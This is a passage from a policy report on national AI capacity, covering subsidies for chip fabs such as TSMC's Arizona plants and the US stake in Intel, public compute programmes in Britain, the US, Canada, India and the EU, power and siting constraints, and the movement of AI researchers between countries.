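Guaranteed purchases address a different problem, which is that a fab with too few customers loses money. The Pentagon's Secure Enclave programme, which pays Intel to make chips securely for defence, is close to a guaranteed purchase. But military orders alone are too small to fill a leading fab, so a government that relies on purchases also has to bring in commercial buyers.

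Local governments also compete for fabs. TSMC is considering a $22.6 billion fab in Texas and has told officials there that its decision will depend heavily on a property tax cut, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). A company with several possible sites has good reason to say this even if the tax cut would not change its decision.

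### What a fab in Arizona costs

Published estimates of the extra cost of making chips in Arizona differ widely. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites* attributes most of the difference to tariffs and the cost of shipping materials from Taiwan. A later TechPowerUp article argues that the gap is smaller than people claim, because toolmakers such as ASML charge similar prices everywhere and labour accounts for less than 2% of the total cost. Patel and colleagues describe the Arizona fab as "many times more expensive", which is hard to reconcile with either estimate unless they mean particular items such as construction work.

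By a rough estimate, subsidies could more than cover the extra cost of building TSMC's fabs in Arizona instead of Taiwan. By 2024 TSMC planned to spend $65 billion on three Arizona fabs, with a grant of up to $6.6 billion. If building in Arizona costs 30% more, the same fabs would cost $50 billion in Taiwan, a difference of $15 billion. The grant would cover up to 44% of that difference. If all $65 billion qualified for the original 25% tax credit, the credit would add $16.25 billion, more than enough to cover the rest.

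The table repeats the calculation for larger differences in cost and for the newer 35% credit.

| Extra cost over Taiwan | Gap on $65 billion | Covered by the grant | By grant and 25% credit | By grant and 35% credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $15.0 billion | 44% | 152% | 196% |
| 50% | $21.7 billion | 30% | 105% | 135% |
| 100% | $32.5 billion | 20% | 70% | 90% |

The tax credit provides most of the support, although the grants get more publicity. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of the American subsidies, because not all spending qualifies for the credit and Taiwan also gives chipmakers tax breaks. The 30% estimate also concerns production rather than construction. Even so, the support looks large enough to offset a considerable difference in building costs.

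Neither the grant nor the credit pays for running the fab afterwards. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years, according to NOWnews (2026). Two points of its third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion is about $930 million for all its overseas fabs. TSMC can afford that, since its gross margin that quarter was 66.4%.

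It can also pass on some of the cost to customers. Analysts cited by TrendForce (2025) thought prices at its American fabs might rise by more than 10%. Memory makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, so a 10% rise in the price of the logic would add at most about 3% to the total component cost.

In 2022 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, called the American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility". A fab that TSMC opened in Washington state in the 1990s had taken four years to run normally, and its profit margin stayed 20 to 25% below that of the Taiwanese fabs on identical products. Chang was right that Arizona would cost more. He also expected its chips to be uncompetitive, but the AI boom has left customers with little choice. At the December ceremony TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers he had no more wafers to share, according to UA.News' *TSMC розпочала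 п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*. If demand collapsed, the expensive fabs would be the obvious ones for TSMC to leave half empty.

### TSMC's results in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made chips in volume since the end of 2024, using a 4-nanometre process. Fudzilla reports that it produces around 15,000 wafers a month, rising to 24,000 at its peak, and that Apple takes most of them. Each wafer is a silicon disc holding many chips. Figures in TweakTown's *TSMC is ramping up 2nm production* put TSMC's target for the end of 2026 at about 280,000 wafers a month from its 2- and 3-nanometre processes, neither of which it yet uses in Arizona.

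Manufacturing quality at TSMC's Arizona fab seems good. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that its yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that Taiwanese engineers had already spent more than two years perfecting the process, and that Arizona began with small chips, which are easier to make without defects than Nvidia's much larger ones. The result still shows that TSMC can run an advanced fab outside Taiwan.

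Arizona will get the newest processes later than Taiwan. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production in its second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2027 and 2-nanometre production in its third by the end of the decade, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*. Taiwan started making 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, so Arizona will probably be about four years behind. Arizona is eventually supposed to make 30% of TSMC's chips at 2 nanometres and below, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reports. Even if it reached that share, losing Taiwan would still be a disaster, but American developers would have some supply of advanced chips.

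Investment figures are less informative than wafer production. TSMC has raised its planned spending in Arizona from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. But it has no timeline for reaching that total, according to AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*. In December, Trump repeatedly gave the figure as $365 billion, and the company corrected him.

It's also unclear how much of this the subsidies caused. Trump credits his tariffs, while The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* credits President Biden's CHIPS Act. TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020, before Congress passed the Act or Trump threatened tariffs on chips. Chang says it did so because the American government urged it to. Demand from American customers has since led TSMC to bring its second fab forward from 2028, according to Focus Taiwan, and TrendForce reports that these customers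 are reserving capacity years ahead, partly because they worry about geopolitics. TSMC pledged the latest $200 billion after it secured its grant, so the tax credit, the tariffs and customer demand probably matter more than the grant for that part.

### The government's stake in Intel

Intel, the American alternative to TSMC, did poorly for years and lost $18.8 billion in 2024. The Biden administration awarded it $7.9 billion under the CHIPS Act, the largest grant to any company, and another $3.2 billion for the Secure Enclave program. By August 2025 it had received only $2.2 billion of this, according to Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025).

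The Trump administration then took shares in Intel in return for the unpaid money the company had already been promised. It received 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, about 20% below the market price, for a total of $8.9 billion and a 9.9% stake. Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025) describes the holding as passive, with no seat on the board.

The deal also lets the government buy another 5% of Intel at a discount if the company sells off its manufacturing business. TBPN's *US government takes 10% equity stake in Intel* (2025) calls this a de facto veto over Intel's strategy. This option may be the most useful part of the deal, since an Intel that only designed chips would do nothing to replace Taiwan's fabs. Some analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) wondered whether companies would order from Intel to please the president. Such orders would work rather like a purchase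 guarantee, but companies would have no obligation to buy.

By April 2026 the government's stake in Intel was worth about $36 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). Taxpayers have a large gain on paper, though the administration has given no plan for selling. The share price is weak evidence of whether the United States can do without TSMC. Intel's newest fab, in Arizona, is better evidence. It uses a process called 18A that competes with TSMC's best, and it can start more than 10,000 wafers a week, which is more than TSMC's first Arizona fab at its peak. But Intel doesn't expect to reach normal industry yields on 18A until early 2027, and it still needs large outside customers.

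### Europe and Japan

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 was meant to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors' *Key facts and findings* (2025) calls this "highly unlikely". The share was 9.8% in 2022, and the European Commission forecasts only 11.7% for 2030, as Agence Europe's *EU will not be able to produce 20% of world semiconductors* notes. The market is growing, so Europe would have to roughly quadruple its capacity to reach 20%, according to the auditor quoted in van Gerven's *EU Chips Act “needs a reality check,” say auditors* (2025).

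The Commission had set a target it couldn't deliver, because member states and companies supply most of the money. It was also the wrong target for AI, because market share counts car chips and sensors along with the most advanced processors. TSMC's fab in Dresden will make 16- and 28-nanometre-class chips, which suit carmakers but not frontier AI, so Europe could reach a 20% share and still depend on Taiwan for AI chips.

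The Commission proposed a second Chips Act on 3 June 2026. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) says the first one focused too much on giant factories and too little on advanced design, packaging, materials and demand. The new proposal would do more to find buyers, for instance by matching carmakers, telecoms firms and defence companies with European chip suppliers. Officials expect it to need €120 billion of public and private investment by 2035 and are considering a €30 billion factory for 3-nanometre AI chips, according to Income Magazine's *UE estimează că are nevoie de 120 de miliarde de euro*. Parliament was still considering the proposal in late October, and funding after 2028 depends on an EU budget that governments haven't agreed.

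Japan is subsidising both a foreign chipmaker and a domestic one. The foreign one is TSMC, which is building at Kumamoto. Its second fab there will cost about $17 billion and make 3-nanometre chips from 2028, according to TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026). The domestic one is Rapidus, founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido with technology from IBM. By 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion (more than $11 billion) to Rapidus. The company showed working prototype transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027.

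Rapidus is the riskier of the two. It has never run a commercial fab, and Intel's troubles show how hard it is to catch TSMC even with decades of experience. But if it succeeds, Japan will have a foundry whose research and management are Japanese. Kumamoto gives Japan fabs sooner but leaves the country dependent on a company whose headquarters and best engineers are in Taiwan.

### China's attempt

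China has been subsidising chips for longer. In 2024 it set up its third national chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than the CHIPS Act's entire budget for grants. Export controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a nearly guaranteed market, because their customers can't freely buy the best foreign chips.

China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes Huawei's AI chips without ASML's best equipment, its EUV machines, so it has to expose a layer several times to print what they could print in one pass. This takes longer and spoils more chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in defending the controls, and other estimates were higher, but Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's.

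Memory may now hold China back more than logic chips do. Huawei is barred from buying Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, so it needs a domestic supplier, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is still trying to produce enough. Even if SMIC doubled its output, Huawei might not have the memory to finish the extra chips.

China has shown that money can build a chip industry that works without TSMC, but not yet one that makes enough chips. China's chips are worse and fewer, but it is arguably better prepared than the United States to survive losing Taiwan's chip-making because it already finishes its chips at home.

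### What stays abroad after a fab opens

NVIDIA says that wafers for its Blackwell AI chips are in volume production in Phoenix, but it doesn't say what share of its needs they cover. In an undated forecast, SemiVision expects about 90% of NVIDIA's products to stay in Taiwan.

The other 10% also depends on Taiwan, because that is where TSMC does all of the type of advanced packaging that Blackwell uses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* describes how every Blackwell chip made in Arizona travels some 7,000 miles across the Pacific to be finished. Losing Taiwan would therefore cut off nearly all of Nvidia's Blackwell supply, however much the Phoenix fab produces.

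Companies are expanding chip packaging in the United States. Amkor, an American packaging firm, is building a $7 billion site in Arizona with about $400 million from the CHIPS Act, and expects to start production in early 2028. TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement to use the site and plans to have its own packaging in Arizona before 2029. Intel already packages chips in New Mexico, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million of its AI processors in 2028. In an emergency, Intel would be the obvious place to send wafers from Phoenix, although adapting a chip to Intel's packaging would take time.

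No plant in the United States makes high-bandwidth memory either. It comes from South Korea and from Micron's fabs in Taiwan and Japan, so even the American supplier is partly exposed to a blockade of Taiwan. SK Hynix plans to start packaging memory in Indiana in the second half of 2028, but the plant will need memory chips made elsewhere. South Korean memory would still be available if Taiwan were lost, provided the war didn't spread and ships could still cross the Pacific.

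The machines are less of a worry in this scenario because the most important ones come from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. Materials are a bigger worry because most of TSMC's raw material suppliers haven't opened plants in Arizona, and Taiwan and Japan make most of the base layers on which packagers mount AI chips. Local suppliers can also fail. Impure gas from an American plant recently ruined wafers worth millions of dollars in Phoenix, and the fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million.

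Chip-making also depends on skilled workers. In 2023 TSMC delayed opening its first Arizona fab because it couldn't find enough of them, and sent staff from Taiwan to train local workers. According to Merkur, unions suspected that the shortage was an excuse to import labour. About 87% of TSMC's employees still work in Taiwan, where the company also develops each new process. If the Arizona fab were cut off from those employees, it could probably keep making its existing chips for a while, but it might struggle to fix serious faults and would have no new process to move to.

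### What would settle the question

Governments should track how many AI chips companies finish each month without any step in Taiwan. For Nvidia's best chips, the number is now about zero, and it should start to rise in 2028 if Amkor, SK Hynix and TSMC keep to their schedules. If it doesn't rise, the subsidies will have paid for wafers that nobody can use in the emergency the subsidies were meant for.

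The end of the tax credit will help show how much subsidies matter. If companies start as many fabs in 2027 and 2028 as they did before the deadline, customer demand and tariffs were probably enough to attract the fabs. A sharp fall would suggest that the credit was decisive, though part of the fall would occur because companies rushed to start projects in 2026.

TSMC could settle whether the extra cost is 30% or "many times" by publishing what a wafer costs at each site, but it has little reason to do so while it is negotiating for tax breaks. Its margins are the next best evidence. If overseas fabs reduce them by much more than the 4 percentage points it expects, or if it cuts production in Arizona first when demand weakens, that would suggest Chang was right.

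Outsiders will find it hardest to judge whether TSMC's Phoenix fab could run without support from Taiwan. The US government, which has promised TSMC $6.6 billion, could ask the company to test this by running the fab for a few months without Taiwanese parts, materials or engineers. The test would be expensive and probably embarrassing, but it would show which supplies run out first while there is still time to replace them.

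## Whether public money for data centres and compute access builds capability

Most countries will never make advanced chips, but any government with enough money can buy them. Public compute, computing power that a government buys or subsidises for researchers and firms, is therefore a much more common policy than building chip factories.

Governments pay for computing power for three different purposes. University researchers need a modest number of chips for a few weeks or months, usually free, because their work earns nothing. Start-ups need cheap computing that they can expand quickly if a product sells. A country that wants to train its own frontier models needs a huge number of chips working on the same job. One machine can't serve all three well, because training a frontier model would take up the whole machine for months and force the other projects to stop.

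### How people get access

Most programmes measure access in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of running a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common type of AI chip.

Britain gives away computing time through its AI Research Resource (AIRR), which now offers two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Under the rules in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, which the national research funder UKRI updated in October 2026, researchers in universities and companies can apply for up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. Staff give each application a light review and place it in one of three tiers. Every fortnight they allocate the available time, starting with the top tier and using a partial lottery when there isn't enough. First-time users get priority, and successful applicants can expect to wait about a month. Companies must also contribute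 their own money. Free compute can make up to 70% of the cost of a small firm's feasibility study, but only up to 25% of the cost of a large firm's experimental development.

Ten thousand GPU-hours over three months is enough to run fewer than five chips continuously. The largest awards in the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, were for 150,000 hours over six months, enough for about 34 chips, and that round closed in January. Allocations of this size suit a doctoral student or a company with a prototype, but they are far too small for training a leading model.

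The American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), relies on machines that universities and companies own. Researchers submit proposals, and if a good project needs more time than its chosen machine has, staff move it to another, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Private partners donate some of the capacity, and researchers have no claim to it if a partner stops. By September 2025 the contributions from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud services were paused, according to slides in Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025).

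Canada pays part of companies' cloud bills. Through the *AI Compute Access Fund*, the federal industry department (ISED) covers two-thirds of the cost if a small or medium-sized company uses a Canadian cloud service and half if it uses a foreign one, for projects with compute costs between C$100,000 and C$5 million. Companies can choose the hardware that suits them. But the Government of Canada (2026) announced support for 44 projects on 12 May 2026, more than nine months after applications closed on 31 July 2025. That is a long wait for a start-up, especially when chips improve so quickly.

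In India, private cloud companies bid an hourly price for supplying chips. Approved users pay about 60% of it and the government pays the rest. The government subsidises the use of these chips but doesn't buy them, according to the Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*. Officials advertise a price of ₹65 (about 70 US cents) an hour, which is close to the user's share of the average bid of ₹115 reported in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). A user would pay more for an H100, about ₹92 an hour at the lowest on-demand bid in May 2025. That bid was ₹153, according to veda.ng, a personal site that compiles official documents.

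European researchers and companies apply for time on a shared network of supercomputers. The EU is also setting up AI factories, which offer small companies free support. It is planning much larger gigafactories, where the EU and its member states would buy computing time from private operators.

### What is running and what governments have announced

Ministers often add machines that exist to machines they hope for. The table separates them.

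| Programme | Running in 2026 | Announced | Public money | What users pay | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR | Partners' machines, including Delta (800 GPUs) and Anvil (64) | Permanent national resource | $35 million over five years for an operations centre | Nothing for approved projects | Over 800 research projects since 2024 |
| EU: AI factories and gigafactories | 12 supercomputers, with 19 AI factories in progress | Up to seven gigafactories | Up to €10 billion for gigafactories | Free support for small firms at AI factories | No gigafactory exists yet |
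| UK: AIRR | Isambard-AI (5,448 chips) and Zenith | 20 times the capacity by 2030 | £225 million for Isambard-AI, £36 million for Cambridge | Nothing, with limits for firms | About 1,000 projects in Isambard-AI's first year |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | Over 45,000 GPUs signed up, about a fifth in use | 10,000 more in the latest round | About ₹46 billion for compute over five years | About 60% of the bid price | 237 approved projects |
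| Canada: Compute Access Fund | No machines of its own | None under this fund | C$300 million | A third to a half of the cloud bill | 44 projects, worth C$66 million |

The American operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead, will coordinate the partners and run the portal through which researchers apply. The $35 million figure comes from Bruch (2026), writing for the San Diego centre. According to GovExec (2026), NAIRR would have expired in January 2026 but is becoming permanent. This helps universities plan, but it doesn't increase the number of chips available.

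Europe's gigafactories are still at the bidding stage. EuroHPC JU, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, set a deadline of 12 November and promised operations within 18 months of selection (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). EAIF (2026) had warned in a letter that March that countries whose 2026 budgets were already final would struggle to commit money in time. Those countries did struggle, and EuroHPC JU now gives governments until 4 February 2027 for one of the two lots (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Those sites are therefore unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

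The EU and its members would contribute up to €10 billion to the AI gigafactories and investors at least €20 billion, so public money would cover about a third of the cost, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* (2026). Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, thinks this looks more like a subsidy for private business than a public resource. He is probably right, but that isn't necessarily a flaw. A guaranteed customer can help a start-up-friendly cloud company raise money, which a university supercomputer can't do. It would be a flaw if the operators then sold most of the capacity to large foreign customers, so EAIF wants priority access for European start-ups and researchers. The hardware will be largely American either way. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to the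 EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

### Britain's queue and India's idle chips

The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that every call for time on Isambard-AI has drawn more requests than the machine could meet. OpenMined's *One Year In* reports that American researchers asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours in NAIRR's first year. The Delta and Anvil supercomputers together would need about 13 years to supply that many. Requests for free compute overstate need, because researchers give up nothing by asking for more, but a gap this large still suggests that academic researchers are short of compute.

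In India, by contrast, most of the GPUs that providers had committed were not in use. An official letter, described in the Economic Times and summarised by veda.ng, put the total at 33,099, of which 12,638 had been allocated to users and 7,418 (22% of the total) were in use. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users who can't afford their share of the price. In October a senior official told Business Standard that demand was still too low.

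Price explains some of the difference between the two countries, since Britain charges nothing and India charges more than half. But India also lacks customers who train models. An October analysis by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, found that Indian IT companies prefer global clouds because they serve clients in many countries, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Most Indian start-ups build applications on foreign models, so they have little use for GPU clusters. They are also short of capital. They raised $1.3 billion in a year, or 0.6% of the world's private equity and venture funding.

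Many of the projects that get Indian compute belong to government bodies, researchers and students rather than start-ups. Of 190 approved projects in March, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small businesses, and 36 to researchers and students, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*.

In response, the Indian government now lets providers sell unused capacity to anyone in the world at commercial rates. In the latest bidding round, which covers 10,000 new GPUs, the government will also buy five years' worth of GPU time itself and pass it on to applicants. This moves the risk of idle chips from the providers to taxpayers. Buying every hour of every chip at the average bid would cost about ₹50 billion, more than the roughly ₹46 billion set aside for all the mission's compute, so the government will presumably buy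 fewer hours or pay less for them.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that India's government shouldn't concentrate on compute. He reasons that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls every year without public help, and that chips are worth little after about eight years. He would rather spend the money on data in India's many languages, which foreign companies have little reason to collect. This is a good argument for any country whose chips are idle, but it is weaker as a general rule because compute prices don't fall steadily. Rents for Nvidia's latest chips rose sharply in 2026, and a researcher who can't get compute this year gains little from cheaper compute in 2030.

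Spending on the IndiaAI Mission has been low. The cabinet approved about ₹104 billion over five years, a little over $1 billion, and by February 2026 the agency in charge had received ₹4 billion of it. The government halved the mission's annual budget for the following year.

### How far public machines are from the frontier

Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public computer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100, making it equivalent to roughly 5,400 H100s. Epoch AI's figures for the Inner Mongolia data centre imply that xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s, about 210 times as many.

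The gap in electricity is similar. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Isambard-AI needs about 6 megawatts if each of its chips draws 1,000 watts and if, as NVIDIA claims, cooling and other overheads add less than 10%. The ratio is then about 160 to one, which is lower than the ratio in H100-equivalents, probably because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

At full capacity, Colossus 2 could supply a standard British award of 10,000 GPU-hours in about half a minute. India's 45,000 GPUs would equal about 4% of Colossus 2's capacity even if each matched an H100. They are also spread across 15 providers, so no developer could use them all for one model.

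Sarvam AI, a start-up, received the largest reported Indian award: 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, which Colossus 2 could supply in less than a day. The government reportedly paid ₹987 million of the ₹2.47 billion bill, and its contribution may later convert into a 1–2% stake in the company.

More public money would narrow these gaps only slowly. Alphabet alone expects to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, according to Financial Express. Europe's gigafactories would cost about €30 billion in public and private money over several years, less than a fifth of Alphabet's figure for that one year. They would be a real improvement for European developers, because the EU requires each gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as its strongest AI factories. But Europe would still trail the American leaders, who will have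 built more by 2028.

Most rich countries can therefore afford to provide public compute for researchers and start-ups. A middle power that wants to train frontier models would need more private investment than any of these programmes has yet attracted.

### Electricity and permits

Companies that build at frontier scale already have money, but they are often short of electricity and permission to build. A subsidy doesn't help much with either.

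Colossus 2 needs about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. A developer seeking that much has to ask the grid operator for a connection. The operator studies whether existing lines and power plants can handle the load, and if they can't, someone has to build more. Other projects may be ahead in the queue, including some that will never be built. The developer may also need planning permission, environmental approval and the support of neighbours worried about their bills. A data centre can be finished and full of chips before it is connected to the grid.

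In a summary of a 2026 roundtable, the Atlantic Council describes electricity as a "binding constraint". Global demand for data centres could triple by 2030, and governments that can't add power will struggle to keep up. The participants suggested supplying some sites from local sources instead of the main grid. A company that builds its own gas plant can skip part of the queue for a grid connection, but it then has to find turbines and gas.

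Texas, long one of the easier American states to build in, paused approvals in August 2026. The federal measures in Trump's plan remove only some of the obstacles, because a state government can still hold up investment that the federal government is trying to speed up.

China is adding electricity supply faster than the United States, so if it had enough chips, it could partly make up for their lower efficiency by running more of them. If China ends its chip shortage before the United States ends its power shortage, the American lead in compute could shrink quickly.

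A government that mainly wants private data centres would probably do better to build power lines and make decisions faster than to pay for chips. The power lines would also be useful if the AI boom ended, because factories and homes could use the electricity. A country with a crowded grid can still build a research supercomputer, though, because a 6-megawatt machine doesn't need its own power plant.

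### Where to build after the Gulf strikes

In March 2026 Iranian drones targeted three Amazon Web Services sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. They hit two directly and narrowly missed the third, according to *Who controls data controls the future*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times by Bijan Burnard, who runs two technology companies. He says this was the first time a commercial data centre had been a military target.

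The Gulf attracts data centres because it has plenty of energy and governments willing to invest. The strikes show that a company choosing a site also has to consider who could attack it. Drones are cheap compared with a data centre, which is too large to move or hide. A government that pays for compute in another country, or rents it from a regional cloud, also takes on the risk that a war there will cut off its access.

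The attack came during a regional war and hit ordinary commercial sites, so it is weak evidence about whether a state would sabotage a rival's frontier project. It is much stronger evidence that data centres will be targets in future wars, for the same reasons that ports and power stations are.

Spreading compute across several sites makes each attack less damaging. The EU's rules allow a gigafactory to operate from several sites, even in more than one country. But training a model across distant sites is harder than training it in one building, and every site needs its own power connection and guards. Britain has put most of its public AI capacity in a single facility in Bristol. That is reasonable for a research machine, since losing it would delay some research, but a hospital system that can't stop needs a backup elsewhere.

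### What the programmes have produced

Isambard-AI supported more than 4,000 users in its first year. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* describes Nightingale AI, a health model that an Imperial College London team trained on NHS data, and BritLLM, a language model from University College London that covers British languages such as Welsh. Another team trains models on video of 200 dairy cows to spot illness early. Commercial developers had little reason to build most of these, so they are good examples of what free compute can add.

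American results are similar in kind. The National Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes KnotGym, a simulation from Cornell University in which AI systems try to tie and untie knots. The systems managed simple knots but did worse as the knots grew more complex. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

India has produced more models. By August, Sarvam had released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, Gnani.AI a speech model and Avataar AI a video generator, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI. In November the government presented three more. One, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters and works on computers with no internet connection, which helps organisations that fear a foreign supplier could cut off their access. ZenteiQ trained the other two on Google's chips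 through Google's cloud, so building them still required an American supplier.

Parameter counts measure a model's size, not its quality. India's official total for compute use probably leaves out the largest awards. The government says it has approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, but Sarvam's reported award alone is about twice that.

There is less evidence on firms. The Indian government says hackathons and innovation contests have produced 62 prototypes and 20 AI tools in use at public institutions, but it doesn't say how many start-ups found paying customers because of cheap compute. Canada's awards are too recent to have produced much.

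Safety research is a small part of these programmes. Bristol lists work on the safety and security of advanced AI among Isambard-AI's uses, but doesn't say how much time it gets. The IndiaAI Mission sets aside 0.2% of its budget for "Safe & Trusted AI", about a fifth of what it keeps for overheads and contingencies.

Most of these results come from the people who run or fund the machines. They count projects, users and models but don't compare the supported teams with similar teams that got no help, so they can't show how much of the work would have happened anyway. Where UKRI uses a lottery to choose between applications of similar quality, it could cheaply follow the winners and losers, whose names it already holds, for two years and compare their papers, products and funding. Some losers would get compute elsewhere or win a later round, so the comparison would understate the effect, but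 it would still be far better evidence than a list of successes.

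## Whether policy can attract and keep AI researchers

India's idle chips show that computing power does little for a country without people who can train models on it. Few people are needed to build a frontier model. The seven main papers from China's DeepSeek list 356 authors, and only 31 people worked on all seven, according to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. If other leading developers are similar, a few thousand people do most of the work on frontier models, and a country can gain or lose a lot when a few dozen of them move.

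*The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the early years of computer weather forecasting, after the Second World War. A small group of researchers led the field, and their moves between countries, such as Carl-Gustaf Rossby's return to Sweden, helped decide which countries did well.

### Counting researchers and their moves

Estimates of the number of AI researchers depend on who counts as one. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* gives China 30,000 active researchers, while *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports 52,000. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* says China has more than the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

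Analysts usually study the best AI researchers by drawing a random sample of papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference and looking up where each author studied and works. They treat the country of an author's first degree as the author's country of origin.

This method probably makes China look stronger than it is because, as The Economist points out, Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many top Americans work in secretive companies. National shares can also change when researchers switch conferences without moving country. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) followed 4,181 researchers on language and AI and found that they had shifted papers from their own field's conferences to general machine-learning ones, the category that includes NeurIPS. A political dispute could lower China's share, even if no researchers moved, by keeping Chinese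 authors away from NeurIPS. After a quarrel over the rules for NeurIPS 2026, a member of the conference's organising committee wrote that researchers can't always rely on rules made by others, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

Employment records include people who don't publish. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) uses them to trace moves between firms, and finds that technology companies hold seven of the ten most central positions in the American network. Its data cover only the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, so they can't show who goes to China.

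Another approach is to follow the addresses on a scientist's papers. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) flags a possible move when someone's papers from foreign institutions outnumber those from American ones in a year. Its main analysis includes only people with at least five papers, so it misses many who join a company and stop publishing. The quarter in its title covers all the sciences, not just AI.

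An often-quoted survey found that 60% of non-citizen AI PhDs in the United States reported serious immigration difficulties. It predates the visa changes that began in 2025, and it measured difficulty rather than departure. Through 2018, nine in ten Chinese students who finished AI doctorates in the United States stayed at least five years, according to a CSET study cited in The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*. Most of those who had visa trouble evidently stayed anyway. The survey also missed people who were deterred from coming to the United States.

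### Where leading researchers train and work

MacroPolo ran the NeurIPS study for 2019 and 2022, and The Economist repeated it for 2025, covering 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors. Some of the 2022 figures in the table come from *Beyond Ethics* (2025) and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
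| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with Chinese first degrees, share who stayed in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Of those at American institutions, share with Chinese first degrees | 27% | 38% | 35% |

The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports a similar result for another conference, where the United States accounted for about 32% of papers and mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half.

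The American share of NeurIPS authorship nearly halved between 2019 and 2025, although American output grew. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and more than 5,000 in 2025. If papers are credited in proportion to authorship, American institutions went from about 840 to about 1,700, while Chinese ones went from about 160 to more than 1,900. The American share therefore fell mainly because Chinese output grew about twelvefold. The Economist calculates that China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States by 2028 if the trend continues. That is possible, but the projection relies on a few data points and a measure that undercounts American company laboratories.

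### Who stays in the United States

The best evidence on whether AI researchers stay comes from tracking individuals. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

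With only 100 people, the true rate could be from 79% to 92%. The study also classifies employers by where they are headquartered, so a researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed. Even so, the study shows no exodus, despite years of delayed visas and accusations of spying.

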